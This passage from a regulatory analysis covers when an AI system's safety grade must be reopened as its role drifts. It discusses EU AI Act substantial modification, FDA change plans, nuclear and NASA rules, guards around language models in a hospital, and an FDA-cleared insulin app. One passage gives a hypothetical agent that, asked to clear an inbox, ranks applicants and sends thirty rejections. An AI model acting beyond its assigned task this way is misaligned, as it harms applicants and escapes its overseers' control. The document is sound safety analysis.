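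The best argument for a provisional grade is that the relevant facts become known late. The hospital's IT department learns of the ordering tool when someone asks to connect it, and a tester can then try it with the hospital's own prompt and drug list. That evidence will usually be better than anything the supplier could have produced beforehand, and the organisation that wants the larger role pays for it. The Quebec study of off-label prescribing gives this some support, because the extra harm came from new uses that lacked strong evidence.

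Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. Over a reactor's decades of operation, its owner replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and installs new software. No regulator could have judged all those changes when it granted the licence. But a provisional grade protects people only if somebody notices that the role has changed, preferably before the new role begins.

### What reopens a grade

| Rule | What counts as a change | Who must notice | What follows |
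|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(23), 25(1)(b) and 43(4), for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose | Whoever makes the change | A new conformity assessment. A customer who makes the change becomes the provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(1)(c), for other systems | A new intended purpose that makes the system high-risk | Whoever alters the purpose | That party takes on the provider's duties |
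| US change control plans for medical devices | A modification outside the plan that the FDA authorised | The manufacturer | A fresh decision on whether the FDA must review the device again |
| US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 | A change to the plant, its procedures or the use of its equipment that meets any of eight criteria | The plant's owner | A licence amendment before the change |
| US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.69 | Anything in the plant, its practices or operating experience that bears on a part's safety category | The plant's owner, at fixed intervals | Updated risk analysis, categories and treatment, where needed |
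| NASA's software requirements | Software moves to another class, or its safety criticality changes | The project manager | A new plan, and new terms for suppliers |

Only rule 50.69 sets a deadline for reassessment even if nobody has reported a change. Under the other five, someone has to recognise the event that calls for reassessment, and this is usually the party that caused the event and would have to pay for the reassessment.

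### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system reopens its assessment. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, limits the term to changes that are made after a system goes on the market or into service and that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

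The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, is slightly stricter because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters for language models because a provider that replaces the model often cannot tell whether the system still complies until it repeats the tests.

*Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the customer who already uses it. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

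A provider therefore has some control over its future duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start, but fewer later changes fall outside it.

CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it for internal promotions, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are much harder to judge:

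- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system periodically on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Changing the weights and the cut-off touches neither the code nor the training data, yet it can change who gets an interview.

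The concept comes from older EU product law. CERRE sets out three criteria for treating a modified product as a new one, taken from the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide", a non-binding manual on that law. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. The nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk must have risen. Somebody must also make the product available or, where the relevant law covers it, put it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

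The Blue Guide also says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This works well for a machine, because an engineer can show that a new safety gate does not affect the motor. It is less helpful when a supplier replaces a language model, because the new model may behave differently on any task, including ones the supplier did not mean to change.

The new assessment will often involve no outside body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including education and employment. A recruitment company would therefore decide for itself whether its change was substantial and, if so, assess the changed product. An outside body would assess a dose-suggesting assistant that counts as a medical device, but its maker would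 still have to recognise the change first.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but none appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission has issued guidance on a similar term in cybersecurity law. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, announces that guidance, which includes 67 practical examples. According to CERRE, an earlier draft had manufacturers consider whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Guidelines for AI could use the same method with a different list of harms.

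### When the customer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* covers changes by someone other than the original provider. Under it, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or by changing the intended purpose of a lower-risk system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments in 2026 clarified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

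Most suppliers of general assistants will probably want such a clause, which may also help them stay out of the high-risk class themselves. A hospital that ignores it could owe all of a provider's duties and have no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. This seems reasonable as a deterrent, but it works badly where staff have enlarged the assistant's role without knowing the clause exists. CERRE adds that component suppliers have a separate duty to assist providers of high-risk systems, with no matching exception, so it is unclear how much the clause protects the supplier.

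CERRE's clearest case is a company that licenses a chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered the system.

Its next case, which is more typical of how roles grow, is a company that licenses the same chat system as a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some begin to use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and worries that a low threshold would turn very many ordinary customers into providers. It is similarly unsure about university teachers who use an assistant to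 write the sample solutions they mark exams against.

The comparisons seem closer to high-risk use than the summaries do. The Commission's draft guidelines do not treat scoring applications as a narrow procedural task, and systematically comparing candidates serves much the same purpose. But Article 25 depends on someone modifying the intended purpose, and here no manager has made a decision. The company may not learn of the practice until a rejected applicant complains.

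### One update, four linked systems

In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, with more cautious doses for patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients' vital signs on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest. System D uses C's predictions to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Each system has passed its own assessment.

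A's vendor then releases a routine update, trained on more recent patients, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the old version overrated the risk of many patients in their eighties. C used to give these patients its tight thresholds, and C's vendor validated the alarms for that group with those thresholds. After the update, these patients get the loose thresholds, and an alarm that used to sound early may come late. System D may then release a bed that the patient still needs.

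The update improved A, and nobody has modified B, C or D. Only the hospital knows how all four connect, so it seems best placed to decide when to retest them together. It can do this only if A's vendor announces the update before installing it. CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the operator that links their products.

### Four layers of change

CERRE proposes that future guidance sort changes by where they occur:

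- **Model.** Examples include further training on new data, training on new human feedback, and a change of architecture.
- **System.** Developers add tools, data sources or software that lets the model act in several steps, or they revise the standing prompt in a way that unlocks new capabilities.
- **Safeguards.** Somebody replaces a filter, reconfigures it or moves a safety threshold.
- **Organisation.** The arrangements for human oversight change, or responsibility for monitoring passes from one party to another.

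The list is useful because many organisations track only changes to the model, so they would miss everything that happened to the hospital assistant. The new prompt and the ordering tool belong to the system layer, and a higher dose limit in the prescribing software would belong to safeguards. Two events are hard to place in the list. The regional health service connects its prescribing program without changing anything inside the hospital, and doctors stop reading the drafts while the oversight arrangements stay the same on paper.

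European guidance for general-purpose models is an example of a trigger that covers only one layer. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody modifies such a model. The Commission's guidelines presume that the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and a new prompt uses none. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, objects that modifications that use little computing power can also change a model's risks substantially, and that customers may not know how much computing power the original took. The Commission treats the threshold as only indicative, but it expects few modifiers to become providers.

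Endal and colleagues describe a company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with its own prompts and access to customers' internal documents. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model, because it had barely modified GPT-4. It also concluded that its product was not high-risk, because it excluded high-risk uses in its policy and by technical means. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but they hold only while customers respect the exclusions.

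### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve future changes to a medical device along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises it, changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and sets the performance each update must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

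The maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might commit to a plan for retraining it on images from new scanners. Under the plan, the maker could release a new version only if it missed no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. For any change the plan does not mention, the maker has to work out under the ordinary rules whether the FDA must review the device again.

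This is probably the best available method for frequent updates, since the regulator examines the test before anyone knows the result. But it helps little with role drift, because the FDA expects changes under a plan to keep the device within its intended use. A maker could plan to retrain a dose-suggesting assistant when the hospital's drug list changes, but could not use such a plan to turn a program that drafts letters into one that places orders.

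### How a reactor owner decides whether to ask

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the owner of an American reactor make many changes without permission. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, a document that describes the plant and shows why it is safe. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the rule, lists eight effects, any one of which means that the owner must obtain a licence amendment first. The change would:

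1. make an accident that the report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
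7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

Several features of the rule would suit AI well. It covers unusual uses of unchanged equipment, because operating equipment outside the bounds of the safety analysis counts as a test or experiment. It also covers procedures, including the actions the analysis assumes operators will take and how fast. A hospital could likewise write into its baseline that a doctor compares each draft with the patient's notes. Any decision to drop that step would then require an evaluation, but the rule still would not cover doctors who gradually stop doing it.

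The eighth criterion prevents an owner from making a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. An AI supplier could likewise make a change look safe by replacing a hard test of dosing errors with an easier one.

The owner must also write down why a change did not need permission, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for a customer who decides that a new use of a general assistant is not high-risk. Writing down the reason would take a hospital perhaps an hour and would give an inspector something to check.

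The NRC plans to relax the rule. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is minimal. Owners with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models could also change evaluation methods without the review now required. The current rule is the better one to copy for language models, because hospitals have nothing like the decades of failure data and detailed risk models that reactor owners have.

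The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced Rule 50.69, an alternative way to grade how much special care each part of a nuclear plant needs. The rule sorts parts into four classes by combining their traditional label, safety-related or not, with their importance in a risk analysis. One class is for parts that lack the safety-related label but turn out to matter for safety. A letter-drafting assistant would be in a similar position once another program began turning its letters into prescriptions.

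An owner that uses this method must review changes to the plant, operational practices and industry experience, and update the risk analysis and the categories as appropriate. The NRC requires this review at least once every two refuelling outages, which usually means every three or four years. Under the NRC's inspection procedure, inspectors then select three to five systems and check that the owner has done the review. Because the review covers operational practices, it can reveal a role that grew without anyone deciding it should. A gap of three or four years would be far too long for an AI assistant, whose prompt may change every week.

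Lowering a grade can also require permission. In a newer set of reactor rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, one of the criteria for changes is that a part does not move out of the safety-related class. This is a sensible precaution because an owner has more reason to look for evidence for lowering a part's grade than for raising it.

### NASA's rule for software that moves up a class

NASA sorts its software into classes from A, for crewed spaceflight, down to F, for office and business systems. Under its 2022 software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, if software evolves into a higher or lower class or its safety criticality changes, the project manager must revise the plan to meet the new class's requirements and begin to adjust supplier contracts accordingly.

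Suppose an engineer writes a small program to explore an idea for landing a probe, and the project later decides to fly it. Even if the code is unchanged, the project now needs the requirements, reviews and tests that flight software must have. NASA's safety staff also classify the software themselves or check the engineers' classification, so the decision does not depend entirely on people who want to keep the old class.

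The clause about contracts addresses a problem the hospital would face as soon as it connected the ordering tool, because the hospital's contract covers a program that drafts letters. Unless the contract provides for a change of grade, the supplier can refuse to provide test results for ordering medicine, or charge whatever it likes for them.

### Many small changes

Several updates can together substantially increase risk even if each is too small to trigger regrading. For example, if a provider treats any update that raises the rate of dangerous doses by less than 10% as routine, ten such updates can multiply the rate by about 2.6.

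CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the substantial-modification rules, so that providers do not hesitate to improve their systems. It also suggests, as a possible safeguard, periodically reassessing whether a series of small changes has added up to a substantial one, but warns that this would raise compliance costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to its project, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule on updates. The suggested reassessment is more persuasive because it would work against that interest.

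A periodic review also has to use the right comparison. Under the nuclear rule, the owner updates the safety report to include each approved or evaluated change, then compares the next change with the current plant. Small increases could therefore accumulate without limit. For radiation doses, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed addresses this by treating an increase as minimal only if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Ten increases of the full tenth leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original margin, and no number of them can cross the limit.

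A hospital could borrow both ideas by setting a maximum error rate that applies however many updates the system receives, and by rerunning the original tests on the current version instead of comparing it only with last month's. A role has no equivalent of an error rate, but the hospital can keep the list of tasks, tools, recipients and human checks from the first assessment and compare it with current practice.

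### General-purpose systems and agents

Identifying a substantial modification requires an assessed baseline, which most general-purpose systems lack. CERRE recognises that the rules on substantial modification therefore do not apply directly to these systems, and recommends that the Commission clarify when their use in a high-risk area makes them high-risk.

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines would bring more of these systems into the high-risk class from the start, and so require an initial assessment. That might not help much with later changes, because if a supplier assesses an assistant for every office task, hardly any later use counts as a new purpose. A customer can set a more useful baseline when it adopts the system by recording what its staff will use it for and who will check the results. This takes little effort, though the AI Act does not require it for an ordinary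 assistant.

AI agents make the problem harder because they can plan, use tools and carry out a task in many steps without further instructions. CERRE is concerned that an agent with access to a whole organisation's systems may do high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. For example, a manager might tell an agent to clear an overfull inbox. The agent finds forty job applications, ranks them and sends rejections to the thirty it ranked lowest. Article 25(1)(c) fits this case badly, since nobody has modified the agent's purpose. CERRE proposes only that future guidance divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it acts.

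It may be more practical to review an agent's grade when it gains a permission than when it is given a new purpose, because an IT department can see that an agent has access to job applications, or can send messages outside the company, before it uses that access or sends any. The drawback is that an agent with very broad access would need a high grade even if it only arranged meetings. Many organisations would find that excessive, though they could avoid it by granting less access.

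### Providers who cannot see what customers do

A supplier that sells access to a model over the internet may have many thousands of customers, and CERRE thinks it may be impossible to monitor every use. CERRE also finds nothing in the AI Act that directly requires a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. It is unclear whether providers must look for modifications themselves. Closer monitoring would have drawbacks, since a hospital has good reasons not to let a supplier read its patients' letters.

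The customer knows about its own prompts, tools and working practices, and the supplier knows when it replaces the model, so it makes sense for each to report what it knows. CERRE recommends clearer notification duties in both directions. Until those exist, a contract can require the supplier to announce new versions in advance and the customer to report any use outside the agreed list. Neither party can report a link that a third organisation has added without telling them.

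### Safety cases that monitoring keeps up to date

A safety case normally describes a system at one moment, and engineers revise it when they know something has changed. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed using data from live operation to update the argument throughout a system's life. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to the most capable AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

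For each claim or assumption in the written argument that might stop being true, engineers choose something to measure and set a threshold. The UL 4600 standard calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. Software collects the data and, when a value crosses its threshold, flags the claim or assumption and every conclusion that depends on it. People then decide whether to repair the argument, restrict the system or withdraw it. The software can find the affected parts quickly, but it cannot judge whether the remaining evidence is good enough.

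Suppose the hospital's safety case includes the claim that the assistant states a dangerously high dose in no more than one letter in 10,000. The hospital sends 200 letters a day, or 6,000 in thirty days, and a separate team finds every dangerous dose. At the claimed rate, the team would find 0.6 such letters a month on average, and an alarm set to sound at three letters in a month would sound falsely in about 2% of months. If the true rate were ten times the claimed one, the alarm would sound in about 94% of months. But if the rate had only doubled, it would sound in about 12%, so the hospital could easily go half a year without noticing.

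The tenfold increase also means about six dangerous letters in the month before anyone acts, so indicators that change before patients are harmed are more valuable. The hospital could count how often doctors correct a dose, how often the dose limit blocks one, and how many requests concern tasks outside the agreed list. These counts are harder to interpret, since fewer corrections may mean that the assistant has improved or that doctors have stopped reading.

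Monitoring also cannot update claims that nobody wrote down. The hospital's indicators would stay normal on the day the regional service began turning letters into prescriptions, because the letters had not changed. Assurance therefore needs both live data and named triggers.

### Triggers for the hospital assistant

The hospital could give the job to a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for the safety of its software. During a new assessment, the assistant would keep to the last role the officer approved. The index numbers below come from the military matrix.

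1. **A new task in the prompt.** Whoever edits the prompt sends the officer the new wording before using it. Suggesting doses means index 2 with several independent checks, or index 1 without them.
2. **A new tool or permission.** The IT department withholds access until the officer has graded the new role. The ordering tool brings the assistant to index 1.
3. **A new recipient.** Agreements on sharing data require other organisations to tell the hospital before any program acts on its letters. The officer then grades the letters by what that program does with them.
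4. **A new model version.** The supplier announces it in advance. The role and the grade stay the same, but the hospital repeats the original dose tests before switching.
5. **A weaker safeguard.** The pharmacy informs the officer before it raises a dose limit or stops reviewing suggestions. The assistant may no longer qualify for index 2.
6. **A fall in checking.** The officer occasionally plants errors in practice drafts and counts how many the doctors catch. If they miss more than an agreed share, the officer grades the assistant as though no doctor checked it.
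7. **The calendar.** Every six months, even if nobody has reported anything, the officer compares the assistant's tasks, tools, recipients and checks with those in the first assessment.

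## Restricting the role by design so that the grade holds

The hospital's list of triggers works only if somebody notices each change and tells the safety officer. Engineers can reduce that dependence by limiting what the assistant can cause. If a simple, well-tested program checks every medication order and blocks the dangerous ones, a new prompt can change what the assistant requests but has much less effect on what reaches the patient. The assistant can then keep a low grade whatever people ask it to do, because the high grade applies to the checking program.

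Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a detailed case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that nobody yet understands trained models well enough to show that they are free of serious faults, and that testing cannot make up for this. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is about even. Airliners must not suffer a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way.

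### How a guard takes over the high grade

Braband and Schäbe treat a system as a black box, ignoring how it works inside. This view helps explain why adding a guard can lower the grade a model needs. If analysts treat the model and its guard as one box, only the outputs the guard lets through matter. The combined box still needs the high grade, but most of the evidence for it can come from the guard.

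For the hospital's ordering tool, engineers would take these steps:

1. Define the harm in terms a program can check, such as an order above the maximum dose of that drug for the patient's weight and kidney function.
2. Give the guard the grade that the ordering function would need without it.
3. Put the guard in the prescribing software, where every order must pass through it, and prevent the assistant from changing its code, limits or data.
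4. Decide what happens to a blocked order. A pharmacist should get an alert, since a patient who receives no medicine may also come to harm.
5. Review and test the guard to its grade by conventional methods.

Engineers call the separation in step 3 partitioning. It stops faults in the rest of the system from affecting the critical parts, and keeps those parts small. A dose check might need a few hundred lines of code and a table of limits, which reviewers can read in full.

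The saving in effort can be very large. To accept a component on its operating record alone, Braband and Schäbe would want at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand copies running continuously would take about four months to reach the SIL 1 figure and 34 years to reach the SIL 4 figure. A supplier that replaces its model twice a year would never reach the SIL 4 figure, whereas a dose check can stay the same through every new version of the model.

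Not every guard can work without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so this guard needs no AI. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because anything that checks its path must first recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes AI. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path, so even a perfect rule about safe distances could not have worked with that information.

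Sometimes it is better to restrict the system's role. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle could run on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. Similarly, the hospital could let its assistant order only drugs for which pharmacists have agreed fixed limits.

### What independence requires

Suppose the assistant places 1,000 orders a day and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. The guard misses one dangerous dose in 1,000. If the guard's failures are independent of the assistant's, a dangerous dose gets through once in a million orders, or about once every three years.

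Now suppose that the guard takes the patient's weight from a summary the assistant wrote, and that 5% of the dangerous doses result from a wrong weight in that summary. The guard checks those doses against the same wrong weight and passes them, so a dangerous dose gets through about every 20 days. The guard therefore needs its own source of information, such as the weight a nurse entered in the record.

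Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with only one, but they see no feasible way to demonstrate that the components fail independently. Some cases are difficult for all the components. For instance, the model and a standard table may both get the dose wrong for a patient on dialysis.

A very simple guard partly avoids this problem, because assessors can estimate the probability that it contains any fault instead of how often it fails. Whether the guard has a fault does not depend on which order comes next, so they can multiply this probability by the model's error rate without assuming that the two components fail independently. If they are 99.9% confident that the dose check is fault-free, they again arrive at one dangerous dose in a million orders. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards of this quality as "possibly perfect".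 The method does not help with harms that the engineers left out of the guard's specification.

A guard does not always keep the risk constant. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant propose dangerous doses ten times as often. If the guard still misses one in 1,000, a dangerous dose now gets through every 100 days instead of every 1,000. The risk to patients rises tenfold, but both components keep their grades. The hospital should therefore set a limit on how often the guard has to act, and regrade the assistant if the guard acts more often than that.

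### Splitting one requirement between two components

The car standard ISO 26262 has explicit rules for dividing a safety requirement between two components. Each component must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and developers must show that one cannot bring down the other and that no single cause is likely to disable both. They may then use any of these splits:

| Grade of the original requirement | Permitted grades for the two components |
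|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

A guard with a language model behind it fits the split into D, the most demanding grade, and QM, ordinary quality management. The guard must meet D in full, and the model needs only QM. Developers must still test the complete system, guard and model together, to the original grade.

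Other industries give guards less credit. In civil aviation, the guidance document ARP4754 also lets developers divide a function whose failure would be catastrophic, but if one component is at level A, the other can be no lower than level C. A language model behind a perfect guard would still have to meet level C, and nobody has a settled way to show that it does. Under the American military matrix, software that controls a catastrophic hazard stays at index 1 with one independent safeguard and reaches only index 2 with several.

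So a guarded model can have a low grade under the car industry's rules but not under the other two schemes. The stricter rules seem wiser for language models because independence is so hard to prove.

### Grading AI by its place in the system

Some newer schemes grade AI by where it sits in relation to the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It divides these arrangements into usage levels:

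- **A1:** AI is part of a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions automatically. It might only run diagnostics, for example.
- **B1 and B2:** Engineers use AI only while developing the system, with automated decisions possible at B1 but not at B2.
- **C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often.
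- **D:** AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

A guard is meant to move the model from level A1 to level C, or ideally D. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and worked examples. Work on the requirements began in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. No part appears to have been published by early December 2026.

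The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its AI levels on how much authority people keep. In its 2024 concept paper, level 1A AI helps people gather and analyse information, and level 1B AI helps them decide. Level 2A AI carries out actions that a person directs, while level 2B AI decides and acts under a person's supervision. At level 3A, people step in only when the system alerts them, and at level 3B, nobody supervises the system.

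Neither scheme was written with hospital paperwork in mind, but the assistant fits roughly as follows.

| Assistant's role | TR 5469 level with a separate dose check | TR 5469 level without one | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters | C, if the check covers drugs named in the letter | A2 | 1A |
| Suggests doses | C | A2 | 1B |
| Places orders | C | A1 | 2A if a doctor directs each order, 2B if a doctor only supervises |
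| Places orders that nobody checks | C | A1 | 2B on paper, 3B in practice |

With a dose check in place, the usage level stays at C from the first letter through to the orders that doctors no longer read, while the EASA level rises across almost the whole scale. A hospital that recorded only the usage level would see no change when doctors stopped checking. That is a problem because the dose check misses some errors the doctors used to catch, such as a safe dose of the wrong drug.

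### Components built before their use is known

A company that makes computer chips for cars often has to finish a chip before any car maker has designed the brakes or steering it will control. In ISO 26262, such a chip is a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a role for the chip, a grade and certain protections around it, then develops the chip to fit these assumptions. It writes the assumptions in a safety manual, and every car maker that uses the chip must check them against its own design.

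For example, the chip's manual might list the assumption that a separate timer will restart the chip if it stops responding for 50 milliseconds. A car maker whose design has no such timer must add one, have the chip changed or show that the difference does no harm. The same chip can therefore go into many products without anyone having to predict them all.

The supplier of a general-purpose AI system could similarly list its assumptions in the manual, for example that a clinician compares every draft with the patient's notes, that no other program acts on the text, and that every medication order passes through an independent dose check. The hospital would confirm each assumption before using the assistant, and again before connecting a tool. This list would be more useful than a declared purpose like "helps with clinical documents", because an inspector can visit the ward and see whether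 the dose check exists. Bloomfield and Rushby also want AI developers to provide interfaces that make it easier for others to build such protections around their products.

The comparison with chips has limits. A chip maker can usually promise a failure rate if the assumptions hold, but a model supplier can rarely say how often its product will make a dangerous mistake in a particular hospital's letters. The supplier might also pass nearly all the risk to its customers by assuming that "a qualified professional verifies all output". Car makers employ engineers to read safety manuals, while the person who edits the hospital's prompt may not know that a manual exists. Written assumptions would still be clearly better than a list of prohibited uses if someone at the hospital is responsible for checking them.

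### A language model in front of an insulin calculator

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, uses a language model in a deliberately restricted role. The FDA (2025) cleared the app on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator. The company (UpDoc, 2026) announced the clearance six months later and described the app as the first medical-device software with "patient-facing large language models".

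A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken, by typing or by talking to a conversational agent. A separate part of the software, the Clinical Service, handles the clinical side. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

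*The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the dosing logic as a locked algorithm, with the language model handling the conversation. Sharif Vakili, a doctor and the company's chief executive, similarly said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the agent adjusts a patient's medication only within bounds the physician has authorised beforehand, and that physicians still double-check the system.

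The restriction also has legal force. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* includes a predetermined change control plan that covers five kinds of change, such as adding languages or sources of blood sugar data. The dosing logic must remain deterministic through all of them, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The guard's own limits can still change, because the plan lets the company update the maximum dose that clinicians can set and add dosing features for meals, but only after the required tests and clinical review.

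There is less public evidence about the conversation than about the calculation. The FDA held the software documentation to the standard for a "major level of concern" because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient. But its summary never mentions a language model and gives no figure for how accurately the agent records what patients tell it. The company tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing for the clearance. Vakili cites a randomised trial in which 81% of patients got their blood sugar under control within two months, against about 25% with standard care. The trial used an earlier research system, so it supports this way of delivering care more than the present language model.

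*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, argues that the main remaining risk is whether the model extracts and passes on the right facts. That seems correct. If a patient says "two-forty, no, one-forty" and the model records 240, the calculator will give the wrong dose even though it is working properly. The 20% limit makes a single mistake less dangerous, but four consecutive 20% increases would double the dose, and a clinician can allow increases as often as every three days. The app would then depend on the clinician's maximum dose, or on the patient noticing the error. Having the agent read each number back for confirmation would be an easy safeguard to add.

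It is also unclear how long the role will stay narrow. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the approach works for any chronic disease. In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. The existing clearance would not cover a major change in intended use, so the company would need to return to the FDA before selling such a product.

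### Where guards fall short

Insulin suits this design because a dose is a number, which a simple program can check. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard depends on well-defined safety requirements, since it has to recognise when something has gone wrong. A discharge letter can be dangerous because it omits that the hospital stopped a blood thinner or presents a suspicion as a diagnosis. No simple program can find every such error. The hospital could have a second language model review the letters, but engineers could not assure that guard by conventional methods either, and it might miss the same errors as the first model.

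A better response is to take the most dangerous content out of the free text. The prescribing software could copy the medication list directly from the patient's record, and the assistant would write only the account of the hospital stay. A program could then compare any drug or dose in that account with the list. The signing doctor would still have to catch a missing warning. The assistant may be easier to guard when it places orders than when it writes letters, because a program can check an order's drug, dose, route and time against fixed rules.

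Each new tool gives the assistant another way to act, which the guard may not cover. If the hospital adds a messaging tool, the assistant can message a dose to a nurse without going through the prescribing software. Engineers can close some of these gaps by guarding the point where harm would occur. For example, an infusion pump with its own dose limit will reject an excessive dose wherever the instruction came from. Engineers can also block all of the assistant's connections by default and open each one only when a guard covers it.

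The hospital cannot guard systems it does not run, such as a regional program that turns the hospital's letters into prescriptions. Bloomfield and Rushby think failures of whole systems often come from drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who found unrecognised hazards in an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs when they included the people and institutions around it.

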